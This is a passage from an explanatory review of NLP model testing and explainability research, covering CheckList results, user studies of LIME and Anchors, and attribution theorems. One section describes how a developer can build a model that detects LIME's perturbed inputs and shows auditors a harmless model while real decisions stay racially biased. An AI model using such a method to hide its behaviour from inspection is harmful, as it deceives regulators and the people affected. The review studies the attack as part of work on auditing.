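| Neutral words between the negation and the adjective | MFT | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | MFT | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose which tests to publish partly for their high failure rates, so the table doesn't show how often these services failed in ordinary use. It also describes the services as they were when tested, and the same companies' services may not fail today.

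Even so, some of these failures are remarkable for paid products. All three commercial services misclassified nearly every sentence like "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't." Adding a meaningless link or username changed Amazon's answer for a quarter of tweets. Google's service often rated a tweet as more positive after a phrase such as "You are lame" was added.

BERT failed 84.8% of the sentences with negation at the end, despite its 91.5% accuracy on the SST-2 sentences that contain negation. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of the sentences with negation at the end and 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor," but it failed 30.2% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the talk that failing a test doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the capability the test is named after, because language skills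 overlap. The sentence about the pilot, for example, also requires a model to keep track of a clause across an interruption. They recommended using invariance tests to separate the possible causes.

### Why two research models failed on neutral sentences

BERT failed 94.6% of the neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed 81.8%. These failure rates mostly result from how Ribeiro and colleagues set up the comparison. As Luz de Araujo and Roth point out, SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative, but the CheckList tests also use neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted a prediction as neutral if the model's probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. But training on two labels pushes a model's probabilities toward 0 or 1, and no training example taught BERT or RoBERTa to give a probability in that middle range.

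The missing "neutral" label also affects sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where BERT failed 98.4% and RoBERTa 95.4%. Amazon's service failed 74.2% on that test even though it could answer "neutral". The missing label doesn't explain BERT's result on negation at the end of a sentence either. That test accepted either positive or neutral when the writer had expected something bad, so BERT failed those sentences only when it leaned clearly toward negative.

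BERT and RoBERTa did better than all three commercial services on almost every test that didn't depend on the "neutral" label. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising because the companies advertised their services for social media and regularly improved them with customer feedback, while the research models had learned sentiment only from movie reviews.

The missing "neutral" label also complicates the fairness results. For sentences of the form "I am a black woman", the commercial services always predicted "neutral". BERT always predicted "negative" when the description was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" when it was "Asian" or "straight". Having only two labels explains why BERT didn't predict "neutral", but not why its predictions differed between these groups.

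### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

Quora Question Pairs is a dataset for training models to recognize when two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 91% on it, better than people do, but failed tests of very simple distinctions. BERT labeled 98.0% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" as duplicates, and RoBERTa labeled 34.4% as duplicates. Both seemed to rely heavily on shared names. When a name was replaced in only one of two duplicate questions, such as "Donald Trump" with "John Green", BERT still labeled the questions duplicates 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

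Swapping the order of the two questions changed BERT's answer for 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa's for 2.2%. These are among the lowest failure rates that Ribeiro and colleagues published, but the failures are the hardest to defend. People can disagree about whether "accredited" changes the meaning of a question, but whether two questions are duplicates doesn't depend on their order.

The reading comprehension tests used a larger version of BERT that scored 93.2 out of 100 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?", the model answered "Mark". It failed every test case of this kind.

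One of these tests gave the model sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked "Who is a doctor?" The table shows how often the model chose the wrong person.

| Profession | Right answer is the woman | Right answer is the man |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

The sentences in the four groups are identical except for the names and the profession, so trouble with negation can't explain the differences between groups. The model often seems to have ignored the "not" and relied on a stereotype, which gave the right answer whenever the sentence matched the stereotype. An average across the groups would hide these differences and make it look as if the model just handled negation badly.

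These tests can seem unfair, because SQuAD contains no paragraphs as short as "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." Ribeiro and colleagues accepted in their talk that this makes some of the failures unsurprising, but replied that datasets don't reflect the real world either, and that training data will never cover everything people might write. This is a good answer for the sentiment services, since customers do write short, blunt sentences about airlines. It is less convincing for reading comprehension, because few people would need a model to answer such a simple question. A 100% failure rate there is evidence that the model lacked a basic skill, but a poor estimate of how often its users would get wrong answers.

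### A five-hour session at Microsoft

CheckList also examines whether people other than its developers could use the method to find bugs. The study involved the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own collections of difficult cases, including negation and emojis, and added new examples whenever customers reported a problem.

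The session lasted about five hours. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the method without showing the tests they had already written, and helped with the programming. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them MFTs, and had time to run about 20. Many overlapped with the existing tests, but others were new, including tests of hashtags such as "#IHateYou", implied criticism such as "I wish it was good", and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as "There was no AC".

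The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. Team members said that CheckList tested negation more thoroughly than their own negation benchmark, and that they would definitely use the method in future. This is encouraging, because the service had already been through many rounds of testing. But Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many bugs the team found, and experts concentrating for five hours might have found new bugs with any method. Ribeiro also worked for Microsoft, so the team was assessing a colleague's idea. He told the Allen School that researchers at Google and Amazon had responded positively too.

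### A comparison with 18 people

The second study had a control group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people, eight from industry and ten from universities, who had all taken a graduate course in natural language processing or had equivalent knowledge. Each spent two hours, including time for instructions, writing tests for the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Only one participant had worked with the Quora data before.

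All 18 participants had the validation data and instructions to explore different capabilities of the model. Six received no other help, six also received short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and six received the descriptions, the templates and the word suggestions. To save time, everyone wrote only MFTs. Afterwards, they rated the severity of each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). The table gives averages per person. A bug counts as serious if its rating was at least 3, which meant it was worth investigating and fixing.

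| | No extra help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

With the full set of tools, people found nearly three times as many serious bugs, 6.2 on average instead of 2.2. The list of capabilities alone, which is about a page of text and needs no software, accounted for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. People without the list mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typos, and none of them tested negation, coreference or the order of events. People with the list covered everything on it. They also seem to have chosen better tests, since about 54% of their tests found a serious bug, compared with 38% for those without help.

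Templates greatly increased the number of test cases people produced, but people who had them found only 0.7 more serious bugs on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting bugs may understate the value of templates, because a person can often see that a model is failing after five examples. Comparing two models or checking whether a fix has worked takes many more. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that people without templates sometimes tested the right idea, such as negation, but missed the bug because they tried too few variations.

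Each group had only six people, so one unusually good tester could noticeably shift an average. Still, the gap between the group with no help and the group given the list is large compared with the variation within the groups. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap is nearly four times its standard error.

The severity ratings are a bigger concern. Participants rated the bugs they had found themselves, and after two hours of looking for problems they may have been inclined to think those problems mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues asked someone who had written no tests to rate the bugs again, and the overall results were almost the same. This reduces the concern, but it is only one person's opinion, and neither set of ratings shows whether the bugs would have affected Quora users.

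The study also doesn't show how CheckList compares with other methods. The control group had no particular technique, although the Allen School's announcement claimed three times more bugs "compared to existing techniques". Ribeiro and colleagues more accurately describe the control condition as a simulation of current practice, in which even writing extra tests was unusual for research models. Singh, quoted by UC Irvine, described testing in industry as "quite heuristic and ad-hoc", so a written list of things to check could easily make a large difference. To show that CheckList was better than Errudite or SEARs, the researchers would have had to give those tools to another group.

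### Limits that the authors acknowledged

The commercial services passed the fairness tests by answering "neutral" to every sentence like "I am a black woman." Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A service could pass and still treat complaints in different dialects differently, for example, because none of the tests covered dialect. In their talk, they applied the same caution to every capability, saying that a pass makes a developer more confident only that the basics work.

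It is easy to find gaps in the tests even for a single capability. Luz de Araujo and Roth note that the published sentiment tests check whether changing a person's name affects the prediction, but don't do the same for organizations. Complex skills are also more difficult to test. Templates work well for simple negation, but Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that sarcasm would take much more effort, and advised developers to start with the basics.

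The CheckList paper presents the method as a complement to benchmarks and lists several problems that it can't address directly. Some are problems with the data, such as wrong labels, annotators' biases, and confusion between versions of a dataset. Another is worst-case security. An attacker needs only one input that makes a model misbehave and may search through millions of strange ones to find it, so passing tests on 500 ordinary sentences about airlines offers little protection.

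The last problem they list is lack of interpretability, for which they cite their own LIME paper. A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure or how to fix it. In the talk, they replied that developers have to find a bug before they can look for its cause.

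## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

An explanation is harder to judge than a CheckList test, which is useful if it finds a bug that matters. The value of an explanation depends on what people learn from it. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in their 2016 workshop paper that the core question is whether people can accurately predict a model's behavior. Researchers call this simulatability and can measure it by showing people explanations, then asking them what the model will do with other inputs.

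The Anchors study used a similar test, but students could skip any example they weren't sure about. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods under stricter conditions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

### Two tests of prediction

Hase and Bansal's first test was forward simulation. Students studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations for the new inputs, because an explanation often reveals the prediction it explains.

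In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and a slightly changed version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the changed version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Both tests measure an explanation's effect as the student's accuracy in the second round minus their accuracy in the first.

Students could do well on a test like this by ignoring the model and guessing the true label, since a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and chose altered versions of inputs so that the model's prediction changed for half of them. Students had to answer every question.

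One model classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Students saw explanations from LIME, Anchors and three other methods. The decision boundary method lists edits that eventually reverse the prediction. The prototype method uses a model that classifies an input by its similarity to known cases, and shows the closest case. The composite method combines the other four.

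The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different method and dataset, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The responses were split almost evenly between forward and counterfactual questions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

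| | Movie reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
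| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on the income data and for the prototype method on counterfactual questions. Even if no method worked, we would expect about one of the 20 comparisons to look significant at this level, so LIME's 11-point gain is encouraging but may be due to chance.

The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. The interval for LIME on movie reviews runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. Hase and Bansal aimed for only three complete tests for most combinations of method and dataset, so one unusual student could have changed a result substantially. They also showed everyone the same examples, without using submodular pick to choose informative ones, and some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to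 use it.

One failure shows what the explanations were missing. The model labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labeled it negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were replaced. The anchor for the original sentence was "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the changed version. LIME gave small weights to five words, including the three that changed, so a student adding up the weights would have expected the prediction to stay positive. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the negative label correctly after seeing explanations of various kinds.

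Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model made its prediction. LIME got the highest average on both datasets, 4.8 for reviews and 5.4 for income. The composite came second on both, although it improved accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 percentage points. On the counterfactual questions, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to be right when they rated an explanation highly. For movie reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A weak relationship is still possible, but this result makes preferences poor evidence of usefulness, including the students' preference for anchors in the earlier study.

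### Why anchors looked better when people could decline to answer

The Anchors study measured precision only on the examples that students chose to answer, while Hase and Bansal counted all examples. A method can therefore do very well on the first measure and have no effect on the second.

Suppose a person has to predict a model's output on 100 inputs. Without an explanation, they feel confident about 60 and get 45 of those right. If we make them guess the other 40, they get 25 right. They then see an anchor that applies to 20 of the 100 inputs, and decide to answer only those. They get 19 right, but these were easy cases, and they would have got the same 19 right without the anchor. If we made them guess the other 80, their answers would be the same as before.

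| | No explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the person chooses to answer | 60 | 20 |
| Right among those | 45 | 19 |
| Precision | 75% | 95% |
| Right if forced to answer all 100 | 70 | 70 |

Precision has risen by 20 points, but the person can't predict the model any better than before. They have still learned which 20 predictions are safe, which is useful if they can leave the other 80 to someone else, but not if they need to know what the model does with those.

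In the Anchors study, students' precision on the rearrest data rose after they saw one anchor, but the share of all examples they predicted correctly fell from 53% to 24%. On the income data, the share they predicted correctly stayed at about 43%, while the share they got wrong fell from 36% to zero. The income result looks like a real improvement, since the anchor removed many confident mistakes.

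The two experiments also chose their examples differently. The Anchors study drew test examples at random, so students could use their own sense of who earns over $50,000. Hase and Bansal's balanced examples removed most of that advantage. The results are therefore compatible, since anchors can make people more careful about when they predict without making them much better at predicting.

### Replacing the students with a model

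Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed screening explanations first with a method called SimEvals, which trains a second model, called an agent, to do the task a person would do in the experiment. If the agent can't do the task with a certain kind of explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information.

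Chen and colleagues trained agents to predict the output of a model trained on the census data that Hase and Bansal had used. The table shows the agents' accuracy after training on different numbers of examples, next to the human results used for comparison.

| Information given | 16 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, as shown to the students | 94.2% | 100% | 100% | 81.9% |
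| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 91.8% | 96.3% | – |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| No explanation | 82.3% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the agents reproduced the human result, with LIME first, Anchors second and no explanation last. The matching order is weak support for the human result, because the tests differed. Each agent saw the explanation of the prediction it had to guess, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately prevented. The full LIME explanation included the surrogate's estimate of the model's output, so an agent could get a near-perfect score by copying it. When the agents got only the weights, LIME was slightly behind Anchors until they had 1,000 training examples. The human figures also combine forward and counterfactual questions, while the agents did only forward simulation. The agents' results do show that LIME's output contains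 plenty of information about a prediction, but not whether people can use it on new inputs.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

People often see a model's explanation alongside its recommendation, and have to decide whether to accept the recommendation. To do this well, they have to recognize when the model is wrong, which is a different skill from predicting what it will say. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; presented at CHI 2021) studied this in experiments with 1,626 people. Gagan Bansal (not Mohit Bansal, Hase's coauthor) and Tongshuang Wu were joint first authors, and Ribeiro was a coauthor.

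Bansal and colleagues noticed a problem with earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with help from an AI system, but the system alone scored 87.0%. In such cases, people can improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often. The researchers therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blind agreement wouldn't improve accuracy.

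Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answer 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. For the reviews, LIME highlighted either only the words supporting the AI's answer or the words supporting each answer. An "adaptive" version highlighted both sides only when the AI was less confident. The researchers also tried highlights chosen by a person, and for the LSAT they used short written arguments prepared by one of them. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right and earned more for accuracy.

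On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, and on none of the three tasks was any kind of explanation significantly better than showing the answer and confidence alone.

The overall difference was small because two larger effects offset each other. Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was correct. With beer reviews and LSAT questions, this raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. Accepting one more right answer and one more wrong one leaves a person's score unchanged. With book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the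 AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

Explanations written or chosen by a person did no better. They were meant to be convincing and weren't based on how the model worked, so they could still mislead people when the AI's answer was wrong. The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but this didn't significantly improve their accuracy, because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

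A later paper, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), describes contrasting results on whether different kinds of explanation improve accuracy and make people rely on AI appropriately. It cites a 2023 study of income prediction in which feature-based explanations, like LIME's, tended to make people rely too much on the AI when it was wrong. It also describes the evidence that such explanations improve accuracy as insufficient, particularly for data in tables, the only kind for which Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped.

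### Debugging and "what if" questions

A defender of LIME can reply that prediction and advice are the wrong tests, because people in the original LIME experiments could choose between classifiers and repair one without being able to predict its output on a new document. Bansal and colleagues accept that explanations have other uses, such as debugging a model, teaching people a task or meeting a legal requirement. Some of their participants said the highlights helped them read the reviews faster, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

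Chen and colleagues tested two of these uses on Mechanical Turk, with 20 people for each kind of explanation. The first was a simple version of the refused loan applicant's question about what to change. Participants saw the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture and said whether making it longer would raise the predicted price. They were right 69.4% of the time with LIME, 48.6% with no explanation, and 41.4% with SHAP, another widely used feature attribution method.

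LIME suits this question because a positive weight for length suggests that a longer item would get a higher price, which a positive SHAP score doesn't imply. However, results varied widely among participants who used LIME, and Chen and colleagues think that many but not all of them worked out how to use the weights. The data were also artificial, with only two features and a smooth relationship between size and price. A real loan application has many more features, some of which the applicant can't change.

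The second task was to detect a fault in a model's training data. The faulty versions used the average age, 38, in place of missing ages for some of the people earning over $50,000. Participants looked at charts summarizing explanations of 1,000 predictions and decided whether the model had a bug. This reversed the order of the two methods from the first task. People were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% of the time with LIME, which is no better than guessing.

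As defenders of explanation methods argue, a method can be useful without improving people's predictions of a model in general, but researchers have to show that it is useful for each task separately.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its own answer in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's other answers. They used yes-or-no questions that need some factual reasoning, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and changed versions of them, such as one about a sports car. Participants saw the model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the changed version, before and after reading its explanation. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

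Hong and Roth report that explanations from GPT-4 improved people's predictions in a study of 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions. They also gave the task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict more of the answers without help. It made little difference whether the model being explained wrote out its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

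These gains are much larger than Hase and Bansal's, but part of the judges' improvement may come from how they were scored. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer the second answer. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that it often gave no guess. An explanation could then raise its overall accuracy just by making it answer more often. In the Anchors example, by contrast, precision rose because people answered less often.

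An explanation in words can also supply facts that a list of weights can't. If the model gives the cheetah's top speed, a reader can use that fact to predict its likely answer to a question about a sports car, even if the fact played no part in the model's first answer. A self-explanation could therefore help people predict what a model will do even if it isn't faithful.

Language models are also replacing people as participants in experiments on older kinds of explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a serious weakness in this substitution. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations from LIME and other methods. As in Hase and Bansal's design, the classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets the language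 models scored above 70% with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behavior. To score 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because they solved the task themselves and found the same examples difficult.

Explanations produced only small gains for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The gains were clearest when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues also hid the label names so that the language models would have to learn from the explanations. A fake explanation that revealed the hidden name then beat all the real explanations of the type they compared it with. A high score in an experiment like this may therefore mean only that an explanation revealed the answer, and a small gain may mean that the language model didn't use the explanation. Neither result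 is strong evidence of what a person would learn.

For LIME and Anchors on text, the most direct evidence is Hase and Bansal's small experiment, which found no clear benefit but couldn't rule out a useful one. The evidence for language models' own explanations is more promising because people's predictions improved too. But Hong and Roth asked people to predict the model's answer, not to judge whether it was right, and Bansal and colleagues' results give reason to worry that a fluent explanation would also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

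## Are attributions faithful, and do they work for language models?

The experiments with users don't show whether feature attributions are faithful, because people may fail to learn from an accurate explanation of a model or learn something useful from an inaccurate one. The LIME paper's test used readable models, so it can't settle the question for neural networks, and later researchers have had to approach it less directly.

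### Equal scores, opposite behavior

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied two properties that many users take as signs of a reliable method. Both involve a baseline, $\mu$, the reference input or inputs that the method compares with the input being explained. This might be the training data or a single blank input. For model $f$, the method gives feature $j$ of input $x$ the score $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$.

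A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

If a lending model gives an applicant 0.6 and the baseline 0.2, a complete method has to divide the difference of 0.4 among the applicant's features.

Linearity concerns models that simply add up a separate contribution from each feature, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A method is linear if each feature of such a model gets the score it would get if its own contribution were the whole model:

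$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = \Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to every combination of the others, with missing features set to their baseline values. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

Attributions can have both properties without describing what the model does near the input. This table shows two invented lending models that use only income. Each model's score changes in a straight line between rows.

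| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $40,000 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $60,000 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Because income is the only feature, a complete method must give it a score of 0.4 in both models. But a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and nobody could tell from the score which effect it would have.

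The main theorem generalizes this example. Suppose a user has a rule for turning scores into guesses about the model, such as "if the score is positive, raising this feature raises the output." Let $\mathrm{Spec}$ be how often the rule is right about models whose output rises near the input, and $\mathrm{Sens}$ how often it is right about models whose output falls, taking the hardest model of each kind. For any complete and linear method and any rule,

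$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always guessing "rises" gives 1 and 0. The theorem shows that no rule based on the scores can do better than such guessing. It also applies to any other pair of local behaviors, including whether the output depends on the feature at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing models like B. For any behavior near the input and any score, they show how to change the model's behavior farther from the input so that the method produces that score. The proof requires a set of possible models flexible enough to allow such changes, as ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline at least partly outside the neighborhood of interest.

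Because a worst-case theorem might apply only to strange models that nobody would train, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. They proved that for curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the curve at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time, for a range of baselines.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They then checked these judgments by running each network on 20 nearby values of the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case.

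People do read the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took a SHAP score near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

### Does the theorem cover LIME?

Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't cover LIME, which they list among the methods that lack completeness and linearity. LIME can sometimes distinguish models that SHAP can't. A straight line fitted to incomes between $45,000 and $55,000 slopes up for model A and down for model B. But the result depends on the neighborhood LIME uses. If the line is fitted to incomes at every $10,000 from zero to $60,000 with equal weight, it slopes up for both models, which is the wrong direction for B.

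In the experiments, LIME and other local methods did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets but no better on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test poorly reflected how people normally use LIME, because it treated each pixel as a feature instead of using patches, and Bilodeau and colleagues fitted each explanation to only 100 samples. The better tabular results are consistent with the furniture experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people answered "what if" questions more accurately with LIME than with SHAP.

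The theorem also assumes that features can take a range of values, so it doesn't directly cover explanations of text in which each word is either present or absent. The same kind of mistake can still occur there. In the invented review containing "not" and "bad", if SHAP's baseline is the version with neither word, the effects of adding "bad" with and without "not" cancel out. SHAP therefore gives "bad" a score of zero, even though deleting it from the actual review would make the prediction negative.

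### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a user can try random nearby values of that feature and look for a change in the output. If the output never changes, this test never raises a false alarm. Suppose that the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the user tries $n$ values within a distance $\delta$. The chance of detecting a change of size $\varepsilon$ is then

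$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the user would need about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance.

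This is a good argument for behavioral testing, although they don't discuss CheckList. An invariance test addresses a specific question directly. To find out whether the city in a tweet affects its predicted sentiment, the user changes the city and compares the predictions. LIME also runs the model thousands of times, but it then reduces the results to a few weights, from which the user has to infer the answer. If the user already had a specific question, the weights can lose information from those runs but can't add any.

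Attributions are more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to test for. Few people would have thought to test whether the word "Posting" led a classifier to label a newsgroup message as atheist, but it was obvious once LIME displayed it. The numerical guarantee doesn't carry over to language, because replacing one word can change the output by any amount.

### Hiding a bias from LIME

LIME tests a model on artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including Singh, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The paper appeared at a conference on AI and ethics in 2020.

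Imagine a lender that wants to use a racist model, $f$, and knows that a regulator will inspect it with LIME. The lender also builds a harmless model, $\psi$, which ignores race, and combines the two:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real application} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lender can train an ordinary classifier to tell real applications from perturbed ones, which Slack and colleagues found easy. The racist model then handles the real applications, while the harmless one handles most of the perturbed applications that LIME generates. LIME's explanations can therefore make the system look unbiased even though every real decision depends on race. Slack and colleagues built such models with data on reoffending, violent crime and credit, and used the same approach against SHAP.

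The attack requires someone who intends to deceive, so it matters more to a regulator than to a developer debugging their own model. But it also exposes a weakness in $R^2$, LIME's check on the quality of its explanations. $R^2$ depends only on the perturbations, so it could be high here while the explanation was completely wrong about real applicants. A model built without any intent to deceive may also behave differently on perturbed inputs, because it never saw any during training. Researchers are still working on defenses, including one proposed in *SHLIME* (2025).

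### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME chooses its perturbations at random, so running it twice on the same prediction can give different scores. The invented review shows how large the differences can be. The equally weighted surrogate gave "bad" a weight of 0 and missed every score by 0.25. If LIME instead draws $N$ versions at random, the weight varies around 0 with a standard error of about

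$$\frac{0.25}{0.5\sqrt{N}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The 0.25 is the size of the misses, and the 0.5 in the denominator is the standard deviation of a word that is present half the time. With 100 perturbations, the standard error is 0.05. About half the runs would then show "bad" as slightly positive and half as slightly negative. With 5,000 perturbations, the standard error falls to 0.007.

If the classifier simply added up separate contributions from each word, a linear surrogate would fit it exactly, and every large enough sample would give the same weights. Random variation is therefore worst where the surrogate fits badly, which is also where the explanation is least faithful. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate. Small differences in the scores matter more when LIME shows only the top six words, because they can change which words appear.

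More samples don't remove every kind of instability. The choice of neighborhood can reverse an explanation however many perturbations LIME uses, as Molnar found for tabular data. Retraining the model can also change the scores, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this change is unavoidable. They claim that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the method ranks every feature, not that its scores add up to a particular total.

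Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lending model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Versions of the model trained with different random seeds might rely mainly on either feature, so SHAP could rank income first in about half of them. They report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable.

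The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, with no sign of peer review. It also wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both. Caraker and colleagues had a computer check their proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The basic argument is still plausible, since faithful explanations of two retrained models must differ if the models rely on different features. Such differences reflect retraining more than the quality of the explanations, and the 68% figure doesn't show how unstable LIME is.

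### What to explain when the output is text

LIME needs a single number for each perturbed input. A classifier provides the probability of a label, but a language model asked to summarize an article produces a paragraph, and removing a sentence from the article may change that paragraph.

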